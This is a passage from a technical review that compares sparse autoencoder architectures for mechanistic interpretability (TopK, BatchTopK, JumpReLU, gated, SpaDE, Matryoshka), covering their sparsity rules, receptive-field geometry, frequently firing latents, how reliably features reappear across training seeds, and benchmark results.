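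During training, whether a latent fires on one token therefore depends on what else is in the batch. To remove this dependence afterwards, Bussmann and colleagues replace the selection with one fixed threshold for all latents. They find the smallest activation that survives in each of several batches and take the average:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{\text{batches}}\!\left[\min\{z_{ij} : z_{ij} > 0\}\right].$$

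Researchers still use this two-stage procedure, for instance in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, gives it as the standard definition. The switch seems to do little harm to reconstruction. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) tests several SAEs with a threshold that lets through the intended number of latents on average. Explained variance fell most, from 0.8577 to 0.8511, in an SAE trained with ordinary TopK.

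### JumpReLU

A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold $\theta_i$ for each latent and penalizes the number of active latents directly. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, define it as

$$z_i = \begin{cases} p_i & \text{if } p_i > \theta_i, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0,$$

where $\lVert z \rVert_0$ is the number of latents active on the token. A gated SAE with tied weights computes the same kind of function, with $\theta_i = b_i^{mag} - e^{r_i} b_i^{gate}$. The two designs differ in how training finds the threshold.

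On any one token, a tiny change in $\theta_i$ almost never changes the loss. Averaged over many tokens, though, raising it switches the latent off wherever the pre-activation was only just high enough. The gradient of the average loss is therefore

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = (B_i - \lambda)\, q_i(\theta_i),$$

where $B_i$ is the average increase in squared error from switching the latent off at its threshold, and $q_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of pre-activations there. If these borderline activations reduce the error by less than $\lambda$, the threshold rises. For a single latent considered alone, switching it off at strength $\theta$ adds $\theta^2$ to the error, so the threshold settles at $\sqrt{\lambda}$.

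To estimate this gradient from a batch, Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a straight-through estimator, which substitutes an invented derivative for one that is zero or undefined. They treat the jump as a steep ramp of width $\varepsilon$. When $p_i$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the threshold, training uses

$$\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial \theta_i} \approx -\frac{\theta_i}{\varepsilon}, \qquad \frac{\partial \lVert z \rVert_0}{\partial \theta_i} \approx -\frac{1}{\varepsilon},$$

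and otherwise it uses zero. A narrow ramp gives noisy estimates because few tokens fall inside it, and a wide one gives biased estimates. They chose $\varepsilon = 0.001$, with activations scaled so that their mean squared length is 1. The penalty affects only the thresholds, and all the other weights learn purely from the reconstruction error.

JumpReLU SAEs can be awkward to train. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a post by a researcher who has trained many SAEs, describes runs with the original method in which L0 barely fell for the first billion tokens. The post recommends Anthropic's later method, which responded much sooner to changes in the sparsity coefficient.

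### One activation under each rule

Suppose that an activation has three perpendicular components with strengths 1.0, 0.5 and 0.08, and that each lies along the decoder direction of its own latent. If the encoder reads the strengths correctly, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Latent activations | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty, $\lambda = 0.2$ | 0.9, 0.4, 0 | 0.0264 |
| L0 penalty, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 1.0, 0.5, 0 | 0.0064 |
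| Idealized gate, cutoff 0.1 | 1.0, 0.5, 0 | 0.0064 |
| TopK, $k = 1$ | 1.0, 0, 0 | 0.2564 |
| TopK, $k = 3$ | 1.0, 0.5, 0.08 | 0 |

The L1 penalty subtracts 0.1 from each component, which removes the weakest one. The L0 penalty keeps a component if its square is greater than 0.01, so it keeps 0.5 and drops 0.08. The idealized gate has the same cutoff of 0.1. All three rules choose the same latents, but shrinkage makes the L1 error about four times as large as the error under the other two. The ratio $\gamma$ for this activation is 0.88 under L1 and 1 under the L0 penalty and the gate. TopK keeps $k$ components regardless of their size, so it drops a substantial component at $k = 1$ and keeps a negligible one at $k = 3$.

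When components are perpendicular, then, the choice between L1, a gate and an L0 penalty changes only how strongly the latents activate. Directions in a real dictionary overlap, so the three methods can activate different latents, as in the earlier example of four latents in a plane.

In a TopK autoencoder, whether a latent is active also depends on how strong the other latents are on the same token. Suppose $k = 3$ and a token has components of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. TopK drops the 0.3 because the other three are larger. On another token with components of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, it keeps all three, even though two of them are smaller than the 0.3 it dropped.

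If these two tokens formed a batch, BatchTopK would instead keep the six largest values across both, which are 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The 0.3 would be kept only because the other token has fewer than three components above 0.3. After training, the batch no longer matters, and the latent fires if 0.3 exceeds the fixed threshold.

A JumpReLU SAE keeps the 0.3 if that latent's own threshold is lower, however many other latents fire. With perpendicular components, this happens when the L0 penalty is below $0.3^2 = 0.09$. Every latent has the same threshold in that case, so JumpReLU and BatchTopK could make identical choices. *Priors in Time* (2025) explains the resemblance by how each method penalizes active latents. TopK is equivalent to penalizing them by a different amount on each token, whereas BatchTopK penalizes them by the same amount across the batch, much as an L0 penalty does.

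JumpReLU can activate different latents from BatchTopK when some latents are noisier than others, because it learns a threshold for each latent while BatchTopK uses one for all of them. If interference often raises a latent's pre-activation to 0.35 when its concept is absent, training may set that latent's JumpReLU threshold above 0.35, which would also remove a genuine pre-activation of 0.3. A latent with less interference can have a lower threshold.

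When researchers search for a concept and its TopK latent doesn't fire on a token, the concept may be absent, or $k$ other latents may have had larger pre-activations. The latent's own pre-activation can help distinguish these cases, because the encoder computes it before TopK discards it.

### The original comparisons

The papers that introduced these designs compared them mainly on reconstruction at equal L0. They measured the squared error and how much worse the language model predicted the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activation.

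Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared gated and L1 SAEs on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. They gave the L1 SAEs 50 percent more latents to make up for the extra compute needed to train a gated SAE. At many sites in the models, the gated SAEs still needed half as many active latents as the L1 SAEs for the same prediction quality.

Gao and colleagues compared SAEs with 32,768 latents and found that TopK reconstructed activations better than ReLU with L1 at the same L0, and about as well as gated SAEs. With L0 fixed at 128, TopK's advantage over ReLU grew with dictionary size. TopK also did best on next-token prediction when they compared SAEs with 131,072 latents on GPT-2.

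Rajamanoharan and colleagues then compared JumpReLU, gated and TopK SAEs at three sites in each of three layers of Gemma 2 9B. Each SAE had about 131,000 latents and was trained on 8 billion tokens. At a given L0, the JumpReLU SAEs damaged the model's predictions less than the gated SAEs did, and about as much as the TopK SAEs or slightly less.

Bussmann and colleagues compared BatchTopK with TopK and JumpReLU at L0 values of about 16, 32 and 64. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. On GPT-2, it also beat JumpReLU on reconstruction and on how well the language model predicted text using the reconstructed activations. On Gemma 2 2B, the model's predictions were better with BatchTopK than with JumpReLU only at the lowest L0. Some of the JumpReLU SAEs may have been undertrained, because these SAEs trained on 1 billion tokens and the original JumpReLU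 method needs about 2 billion, according to the post on JumpReLU training.

Several teams also had people rate the latents, since better reconstruction would be of little use if the latents became harder to understand. In the gated study, 12 raters judged whether 342 latents were interpretable, answering "no" (0), "maybe" (1) or "yes" (2) without knowing which design each latent came from. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average (90 percent confidence interval 0 to 0.26). A one-sided test gave $p = 0.06$, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues claimed only that gated latents were at least comparable in interpretability.

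In the JumpReLU study, five raters judged 405 latents from 81 SAEs, and their ratings were similar for all three designs. Gemini Flash, a language model, also labeled 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs and then used the labels to predict the latents' activations. Average scores differed slightly between designs, but scores varied much more within each design. Gemini Flash was tested on the same passages it had used to write the labels, so a good score doesn't show that a label works on new text.

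In June 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team tried to replicate the gated and TopK results. Both designs clearly beat L1 on reconstruction at a given L0, with little difference between the two. A blind rating of 100 latents showed no discernible difference. The team described the work as preliminary, but it is useful because they had designed neither method. Bussmann and colleagues didn't test the interpretability of BatchTopK latents, but expected them to resemble TopK latents because the designs are so similar.

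### Latents that fire very often

The designs differ more clearly in how often their latents fire. In the JumpReLU study, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs consistently had more latents that fired on over 10 percent of tokens than gated SAEs did. These latents tended to be harder to interpret, though less so in sparser SAEs.

These frequently firing latents made up less than 0.06 percent of the dictionary in every SAE, or fewer than 79 of about 131,000 latents. Their share of all firing is larger because each one fires so often. L0, the average number of latents active per token, is the sum of all the latents' firing rates. In an SAE with an L0 of 100, 78 latents that each fired on at least a tenth of tokens would contribute at least 7.8 to L0, or about 8 percent of all firing.

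The ranking depends on the cutoff. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues counted latents that fired on more than 1 percent of tokens, gated SAEs had about as many as JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more at higher L0. Anthropic's counts show a similar reversal:

| SAE | L0 | Latents firing on over 1% of tokens | Latents firing on over 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, $k = 50$ | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
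| TopK, $k = 20$ | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| L1 | 38 | 13 | 360 |

The gated SAE had fewer latents than the L1 SAE above the 1 percent cutoff but almost 14 times as many above 0.1 percent.

It is unclear why TopK and JumpReLU produce more of the latents that activate most often. In *JumpReLU SAEs Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, an online discussion of the JumpReLU paper, one of the paper's researchers guessed that replacing the L0 penalty with L1 would remove these latents. The team had tried this and found that it worsened reconstruction at a given L0, but they hadn't checked its effect on the frequent latents.

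Researchers also disagree about whether these latents are errors. Gao and colleagues found that their most frequent latents often came in pairs with nearly opposite decoder directions, and that the less frequent latent of each pair seemed uninterpretable. They suspected a training failure in which one latent cancels the other's spurious activations. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper, reports that most very frequent latents have an opposite, and that the two never fire together. If that also holds for Gao and colleagues' GPT-2 pairs, cancellation can't explain them, since two latents can cancel only on tokens where both fire. A simpler explanation is that latent activations are never negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative.

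Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether very frequent latents come from the model's activations or from SAE training. They used an SAE trained on a late layer of Gemma 2 2B and removed the subspace spanned by its very frequent latents from the activations. A new SAE trained on what remained had far fewer very frequent latents. When they removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of less frequent latents, the new SAE still had the very frequent ones. The result was the same for dictionaries with about 16,000 and 33,000 latents, and longer training didn't reduce the number of very frequent latents.

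This is good evidence that something in the model's activations produces these latents. Sun and colleagues also found that some of them track a token's position in the sentence or paragraph, and others its part of speech. Some late-layer latents promote words that start with a particular letter, and one pair is closely related to how uncertain the model is about the next token. All of these properties are relevant to most tokens, so a latent that represents one of them well has to fire often.

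Individual frequent latents are nevertheless poor candidates for stable features. According to the workshop paper, SAEs trained with different seeds learn the same subspace but divide it into different latents. A design that suppresses frequent latents may therefore have to represent that subspace less directly or leave part of it out. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suspect that this worsens reconstruction, and that gated SAEs may already be close to the best possible without very frequent latents.

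### Why similar ratings do not mean the same features

The interpretability studies sampled latents at random from each SAE and compared their average ratings. They didn't check whether a latent in one dictionary had a counterpart in another, so two dictionaries could get the same average without sharing any features. For example, one might have latents for French and German and the other for legal and medical text, with raters finding all four perfectly clear.

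Average interpretability can also stay the same when a small part of a dictionary changes. If a new design replaced 1 percent of a dictionary of 131,072 latents, about 1,300 features would disappear. If their replacements were equally interpretable, the average would not change, even if the lost features included the one for refusal. There were also too few human ratings to detect even fairly large differences. The JumpReLU study had 135 ratings per design. If about half of each design's latents are interpretable and the ratings are independent, a standard test would detect only differences of about 12 percentage points or more.

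Very frequent latents hardly affect these averages. If they make up 0.06 percent of a dictionary, a random sample of 1,000 latents will contain fewer than one on average. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue in a 2025 Google DeepMind research update that this makes uniform sampling misleading. They explored weighting each latent's score by how often it fires, so that a latent that fires on one token in five counts for more than one that fires on one in a million.

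Scores can rise without any change in the dictionary's directions. Weak activations are often the hardest to explain, and TopK and gated SAEs remove many of them. The Anthropic team suggested that removing them might make its automated test easier, even if the stronger activations were much the same. The team also warned that reconstruction can improve when a method reduces shrinkage without changing the directions.

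To find out whether two designs learned the same features, researchers would have to match their latents and compare the overlap with that between runs of the same design with different random seeds. In their paper on gated autoencoders, Rajamanoharan and colleagues left closer study of the features to future work.

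## Which concepts each architecture isolates, and how reproducibly

Average ratings can't show whether two designs learn the same features, but an encoder's equations limit what a single latent can isolate. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) work out these limits for ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs in *Projecting Assumptions*, and conclude that each design suits concepts with a particular geometry and tends to miss the others.

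### What shape of concept a latent can isolate

Their argument begins with the step that turns pre-activations $p$ into latent activations. To project a point onto a set is to move it to the nearest point in that set:

$$\Pi_S(p) = \arg\min_{z \in S} \lVert z - p \rVert_2^2.$$

ReLU projects onto the set of vectors with no negative entries, because zero is the nonnegative value nearest to any negative number. TopK projects onto the smaller set of vectors that also have at most $k$ nonzero entries. JumpReLU is the sum of a shifted ReLU and a step function, which amounts to a projection onto vectors of zeros and ones, but the sum is not a single projection. Training therefore searches for the best sparse reconstruction only among those the encoder can produce, and each design restricts the search differently.

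The restriction determines a latent's receptive field, which is the set of activations on which it fires. A ReLU latent fires wherever $w_i \cdot h + b_i$ is positive, which is a half-space, or everything on one side of a flat boundary. A JumpReLU threshold shifts the boundary but leaves it flat. A TopK latent fires when its pre-activation is among the $k$ largest. Doubling $h - b_{dec}$ doubles every pre-activation and preserves their order, so whether a TopK latent fires depends only on the direction of $h - b_{dec}$. Its receptive field is a union of pyramids that share a tip at $b_{dec}$ and extend outward forever.

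A latent isolates a concept only if its receptive field contains the activations where the concept is present and excludes the rest. ReLU and JumpReLU latents can do this for linearly separable concepts, those that a flat boundary divides from everything else. TopK latents can do it for concepts that occupy their own range of angles. TopK also activates the same number of latents on every token, so it works best when all concepts have a similar intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which examples of a concept vary.

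If a model stores three concepts along one direction, at lengths 1, 2 and 3, a half-space can isolate the activation at length 1 or the one at length 3, but not the one at length 2. With $b_{dec}$ at zero, a TopK latent can't separate any of them, because all three point the same way.

The same reasoning extends to gated and BatchTopK SAEs, which Hindupur and colleagues didn't analyze. Gated latents with tied weights respond on half-spaces, as JumpReLU latents do, and so do BatchTopK latents after training, when a fixed threshold applies.

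### Tests with known concepts

Hindupur and colleagues tested the argument on data where they knew which concept each point belonged to. They scored latents with

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R},$$

where precision $P$ is the share of a latent's firings that fall on the concept, and recall $R$ is the share of the concept's examples on which the latent fires. A latent scores 1 only if it fires on every example of the concept and on nothing else.

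One test of separability used six clusters of points in a plane, each representing a concept, placed 60 degrees apart and alternately at distances 1 and 3 from the center. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had latents with an $F_1$ score of 1 on a far cluster, but none scored above 0.5 on a near one. A perfect score on a near cluster is impossible because the near clusters lie inside the triangle formed by the far ones. Any half-plane where a latent is active that contains a near cluster therefore also contains at least one far cluster, which limits precision to one half and $F_1$ to about 0.67. If the half-plane contains two extra clusters, $F_1$ is 0.5.

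TopK should have done better, since the six clusters lie at different angles. Its best latent captured the far cluster fairly well, but its top five latents averaged middling scores on both kinds of cluster. It also had the lowest reconstruction error, which it reached by using two latents as perpendicular axes for all the data. TopK therefore reconstructed the data well without isolating concepts, but the test did little to push TopK toward isolating them, because the data had only two dimensions and the smallest $k$ was 4.

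A second synthetic dataset had five clusters in 128 dimensions, with intrinsic dimensions of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs activated more latents on clusters with higher intrinsic dimension, and at most settings they explained at least 80 percent of the variance within nearly every cluster. TopK reached 80 percent for a cluster only when $k$ exceeded its intrinsic dimension. This is roughly what you would expect if a cluster varies equally in $d$ perpendicular directions and each active latent covers one of them, because $k$ latents then explain about $k/d$ of the variance. The experiment used powers of two for $k$, so for the six-dimensional cluster it went from 4, which would explain 67 percent, to 8.

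ReLU and JumpReLU had a different problem on this dataset. When L0 was high, some of their latents fired together across clusters, so they could reconstruct each cluster well without having separate latents for it.

The experiment closest to natural language used a two-layer transformer trained on sentences from an artificial, English-like grammar. Hindupur and colleagues treated parts of speech as the concepts and trained SAEs with 256 latents on the model's 128-dimensional activations. The parts of speech had different intrinsic dimensions, and TopK needed a different $k$ to reconstruct each one well. For ReLU and JumpReLU, the best latent's $F_1$ score varied by part of speech, as did the L0 that gave the highest score.

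A repeat of the comparison on the image model DINOv2 used photographs from ten classes and dictionaries of 200 latents. ReLU and JumpReLU scores again varied by class, and latents in all three standard designs often fired together across classes.

Hindupur and colleagues also built an SAE to avoid both restrictions. Their design, SpaDE, gives each latent a prototype point $w_i$ and computes

$$z = \mathrm{Sparsemax}(-\lambda d), \qquad d_i = \lVert h - w_i \rVert_2^2.$$

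SpaDE uses sparsemax, which projects onto the vectors whose entries are nonnegative and add up to 1. This usually sets many entries to zero but doesn't fix how many. A SpaDE latent fires near its prototype, so it can isolate a cluster that no flat boundary separates. SpaDE scored 1 on both the near and far clusters in the plane, and its best latents also scored 1 on the parts of speech and on a few of the image classes. It can also divide a concept too finely, as it did with one of the six clusters. The researchers present SpaDE as an example of matching an SAE to its data and don't claim it is the best design in general.

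### How far the argument applies to language models

None of these tests used a large language model, and each point belonged to only one cluster, so concepts never overlapped. An activation in a language model is thought to be a sum of many concepts. Hindupur and colleagues say that their argument still holds when concepts overlap, but that the patterns of latents firing together may differ.

Linear separability is also much less restrictive in a language model than in a plane. A flat boundary can produce every division of three points in a plane, provided they aren't on one line, but not every division of four. In $d$ dimensions the limit is $d + 1$ points. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, so up to 769 tight clusters in general position would all be linearly separable. Geometry like that of the six clusters can still occur, for instance where a model distinguishes concepts by magnitude,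 but a shortage of dimensions no longer forces it.

As an example of a nonlinear concept, Hindupur and colleagues cite earlier evidence that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A half-plane can still separate any single day from the rest, because each point on a circle lies outside the polygon formed by the others. A ReLU SAE can therefore have a latent for "Tuesday", but it can't represent the whole circle with one latent.

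Linear probes can help test whether the shape of a latent's receptive field explains why a dictionary lacks a concept. A probe classifies activations with a flat boundary, as a ReLU or JumpReLU latent does, so if a probe detects the concept reliably, such a latent could in principle detect it too. The concept must then be missing for another reason, perhaps the training text, the sparsity level or the seed. Refusal in the Qwen model may be an example, because a single direction tracks it.

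The argument about TopK carries over more readily, because the number of active latents in BatchTopK SAEs varies widely from token to token. It predicts poor reconstruction of complex tokens, but not which concepts will lose their latents.

### How often features reappear under new seeds

Within the limits set by the geometry, what a latent learns to isolate depends on the training seed. Gerasimov and colleagues measured this dependence for individual features by training 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2's layer 7 activations, each with $k = 64$ and 16,384 latents. Every run used the same billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed.

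They took one SAE as an anchor and looked for each of its features in the other 95. The reappearance probability of feature $i$ is the share of those SAEs that contain a close counterpart:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95} \sum_{s=1}^{95} \mathbb{1}\!\left[\max_j \; e_i \cdot e_j^{(s)} \ge 0.7\right].$$

Here $e_i$ is the anchor's decoder direction and $e_j^{(s)}$ is a decoder direction in SAE $s$, all scaled to length 1. A feature counts as unstable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at most 0.05 and stable if it is at least 0.95. With 95 comparisons, an unstable feature reappears in at most four SAEs and a stable one in at least 91.

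The average reappearance probability was about 0.75, but few features were near the average. Many reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. The share of unstable features fell at first as the number of training tokens rose from 10 million to 10 billion, then leveled off at about 8 percent.

Gerasimov and colleagues compared designs, including HierarchicalTopK, at the same layer and dictionary width. HierarchicalTopK trains a single dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of $k$.

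| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |

Gerasimov and colleagues found that, at an L0 of about 60, roughly 1,600 of the TopK SAE's features were unstable, compared with about 50 in the ReLU SAE. The ranking of the designs held at other cosine thresholds and agrees with Paulo and Belrose's results for ReLU and TopK SAEs on GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues didn't include a gated SAE, so its place in the ranking is unknown.

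The ReLU SAE also left about one and a half times as much variance unexplained as the TopK SAE. This may partly explain why it is more reproducible, but the other rows suggest it is probably not the whole explanation. A ReLU SAE with an L0 of 91 and a TopK SAE with $k = 32$ explained almost the same share of variance, yet their unstable shares were 0.6 and 5.3 percent, respectively. Shrinkage also lowers explained variance without changing the decoder directions, so explained variance may understate the quality of the ReLU dictionary.

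Receptive fields don't explain the ranking either, because ReLU and JumpReLU latents both respond on half-spaces, yet their unstable shares differ by a factor of about ten. Gerasimov and colleagues suspect that the fixed limit on active latents causes much of TopK's instability, since switching between a per-token and a per-batch limit made almost no difference. An L1 penalty can also differ between reconstructions that use equally many latents, as with the four latents in a plane, whereas a limit on the number of latents can't distinguish them. Gerasimov and colleagues describe their JumpReLU SAEs as having an L1-style penalty too. The original JumpReLU design penalizes L0 instead, so its stability could differ from the figure in the table.

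The model and layer can matter as much as the design. In a separate comparison of TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents, the unstable share on GPT-2 fell from 21.9 percent at layer 4 to 8.0 percent at layer 7 and 3.1 percent at layer 10. On Gemma 2 2B it was 0.5 percent at layer 18, close to the figures for ReLU SAEs on GPT-2. The ranking by design comes from one layer of one small model, so the gaps may not be as wide elsewhere.

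An SAE can reconstruct well and also have stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several TopK runs, removed near duplicates and built a new dictionary from the features that reappeared most often. After about 2 million tokens of further training, this dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE and had far fewer unstable features. The method requires training several SAEs to produce one, and the result doesn't show that a single training run could do as well.

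### What the unstable features are

Unstable features fired less often than stable ones, on 0.18 percent of tokens on average compared with 0.44 percent. They also tended to respond to the spelling of words. Among features with reasonably accurate labels, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9 percent of the labels for unstable features and 11.3 percent of those for stable ones. For "phrase", the figures were 4.1 and 32.0 percent. For example, one unstable feature responded to words beginning with "Tor", and one stable feature to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Using only the labels, GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable with 88 percent accuracy in a test of 100 features.

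Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the unstable features matter by setting some of the SAE's latent activations to zero. They removed four unstable features for every stable one, to compensate for the unstable features' weaker and less frequent activity. Even so, explained variance fell only slightly without the unstable features and much more without the stable ones. When they put the altered reconstructions back into GPT-2, removing the stable features also worsened its next-token predictions more.

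This is good evidence that unstable features contribute little on average, but averaging over all tokens can obscure features that matter on only a few. If a latent fires on one token in 100,000 and determines the model's response there, removing it would hardly change the average loss, so the masking test can't distinguish it from a latent that does nothing.

Although unstable features rarely reappear one by one, their directions tend to lie in the same part of activation space under every seed. Gerasimov and colleagues measured how widely the directions spread, using the effective rank. If $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$ are the singular values of a matrix of decoder directions, and $q_r$ is each one's share of their sum, the effective rank is

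$$\exp\!\left(-\sum_r q_r \ln q_r\right).$$

This measure equals the number of dimensions if the directions spread evenly over all of them, and is lower if they concentrate in some. In equal-sized samples, it was about 65 percent of GPT-2's 768 dimensions for unstable features and 81 percent for stable ones.

That is still around 500 dimensions for the unstable features. Even two random subspaces of that size would overlap considerably, each capturing about 65 percent of the squared length of a typical direction in the other. Comparisons between seeds provide better evidence. The main directions of variation among one SAE's unstable features captured another SAE's unstable features almost as well as that SAE's own main directions did. A linear classifier trained on one SAE to recognize unstable features from their decoder directions also worked nearly as well on another.

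A synthetic experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues shows one way that features could become unstable across seeds. They created 100 directions in 32 dimensions, 80 of them generic and 20 confined to a single plane, and made each artificial activation a sum of eight directions. TopK SAEs recovered the generic directions almost perfectly under every seed. The features they learned for the plane reappeared across seeds only about a quarter of the time and often matched none of the true directions, although the SAEs did recover the plane itself. The researchers note that this doesn't prove that every unstable feature in GPT-2 arises the same way.

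If a concept lies in such a region, a search for one matching latent could fail under most seeds even though every dictionary can reconstruct the concept from a combination of latents. A linear probe trained on all the latents, or on the activations themselves, would be a better test.

### Comparisons on labeled concepts

Reappearance requires no knowledge of what the model represents. Benchmarks take the opposite approach and check dictionaries against concepts that people have already labeled. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, including ReLU, gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU. They used eight tests, of which these bear most directly on isolated concepts:

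- One-latent probing finds the latent that best separates examples with and without a concept, and measures how accurately it classifies them.
- The absorption test looks for words on which a latent for a first letter should fire but doesn't, because a more specific latent has taken over.
- RAVEL changes one attribute of an entity and checks that others stay put. An edit might make the model place Paris in Japan, for example, while it still treats French as the city's language.
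- Spurious correlation removal takes a classifier that has confused two concepts, such as gender and profession, and checks whether removing a few latents for one leaves the other intact.

The Matryoshka SAE had the clearest advantage. It trains nested dictionaries so that the smaller ones must reconstruct activations without the larger ones. At the usual values of L0 and the largest width, it came first on most tests of concept detection and separation, even though TopK and BatchTopK reconstructed activations better. It led by 30 to 40 percent on absorption and spurious correlation removal. On Pythia-160M, however, it had no advantage in spurious correlation removal. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this smaller model represents the tested concepts too weakly.

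ReLU SAEs did worse than every other design on absorption, RAVEL and spurious correlation removal. They did best on one-latent probing, but only at L0 values above 200, and the scores on that test were noisy and close together. Gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs were often difficult to distinguish, so these results give little reason to expect one of the four to isolate more concepts than the others.

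How ReLU SAEs compare with other designs on absorption depends on how they are trained. In an earlier online release of *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) found less absorption in ReLU SAEs than in other designs, and took this to be a property of the design. When they replaced the training method of Bricken and colleagues with a later one from Anthropic, ReLU SAEs had the most absorption. After inspecting the older SAEs, they concluded that many dead latents had probably caused the earlier result, since a specific latent can't take over from a general one if it is dead.

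Image models allow a more direct test, because researchers can change one attribute of a picture and leave the rest alone. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs on two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. They used photographs of birds with labeled attributes, such as a spotted breast, and everyday scenes with labeled objects. For each concept, they looked for up to three latents that together fired on the right images. They subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size, because larger dictionaries can match more labels by luck.

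They then used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differed in one attribute. If the edit changes a plain breast to a spotted one, the latents matched to "spotted" should switch on and those matched to "plain" should switch off. Let $\Delta_{add}$ be the average change for the added attribute and $\Delta_{rem}$ the change for the one removed, counting $+1$ when the matched latents switch on and $-1$ when they switch off. The score is

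$$\Delta_{add} - \Delta_{rem},$$

which is 2 if the latents respond correctly to every edit. Trained SAEs scored well above zero, while untrained SAEs and random activations scored close to it.

On the CLIP activations for birds, TopK SAEs matched the labels better than the other designs at large dictionary sizes, but their response to edits peaked at a small size and then fell sharply. The matched latents had presumably picked up things that merely accompany an attribute, such as the species of bird. For BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, the scores for label matching and response to edits rose and fell together, and JumpReLU's response to edits stayed fairly steady. On the everyday scenes, Matryoshka SAEs responded less well to edits overall than the other designs, although their results on Gemma 2 2B were strong. The benchmark didn't include gated SAEs or ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty.

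All four designs matched the bird attributes much less well than linear probes trained on the same activations, so a flat boundary was enough to detect many attributes that the dictionaries failed to isolate. JumpReLU's half-space receptive fields therefore can't account for most of its shortfall.

### Why reproducible features can still be wrong

A feature can reappear under every seed without being one the model really uses. Reappearance rules out the seed as an explanation for the feature, but any bias in the method will also produce the same result every time. Principal component analysis is an extreme case. It finds the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most, and apart from sign it normally returns the same ones whenever you run it on the same data. But if a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, principal component analysis can't give each concept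 its own direction.

An L1 penalty could have a similar effect, because it ranks equally sparse reconstructions the same way under every seed. ReLU SAEs had the fewest unstable features on GPT-2 and the most absorption on Gemma 2 2B, which is consistent with such a bias. These results show that a design can rank first on reproducibility and last on a test of correctness, but since they come from different models, they don't show that the stable features are the faulty ones.

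Training with more seeds can't reveal a limitation that every run shares. If Hindupur and colleagues had trained a thousand ReLU SAEs on the six clusters, none would have had a latent that isolated a near cluster, and a researcher who relied on agreement between runs might have concluded that the cluster wasn't there. Agreement between a ReLU and a TopK SAE would be stronger evidence than agreement between two ReLU SAEs, because the two architectures restrict their encoders differently. But both train for accurate and sparse reconstruction, so they could share errors that this objective rewards.

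It is just as risky to infer that a feature isn't real because it appears under only one seed. In the synthetic experiment, the 20 directions in the crowded plane were as real as the other 80, but no individual latent recovered them reliably. A feature found under only one seed may be an arbitrary mixture of real directions or a real feature that the other runs divided differently. Labeled examples and controlled edits can help distinguish these cases because they compare the latent with the concept instead of with another dictionary.

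## How the number of active latents and the dictionary size change the features

The average number of active latents (L0) can lead every training run to the same wrong features. L0 is separate from the sparsity rule, such as TopK or an L1 penalty, which determines how latents become active. Any of these rules can produce a wide range of L0 values. If a TopK SAE with an L0 of 32 and a JumpReLU SAE with an L0 of 100 learn different features, either the rule or the L0 could explain the difference. Dictionary size raises the same problem, so a comparison of architectures has to hold both L0 and dictionary size fixed.

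Song and colleagues held only the width fixed across architectures and tuned each one's sparsity for consistency. On Pythia-160M, TopK had an L0 of 20 and JumpReLU had an L0 of 40, with average cosines between matched latents of 0.82 and 0.49. On Gemma 2 2B, the L0 was 80 for TopK and 40 for JumpReLU, and the averages were 0.79 and 0.74. Because L0 differed in both comparisons, it is hard to tell how much of either gap in consistency comes from the activation function.

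### When too few latents can fire

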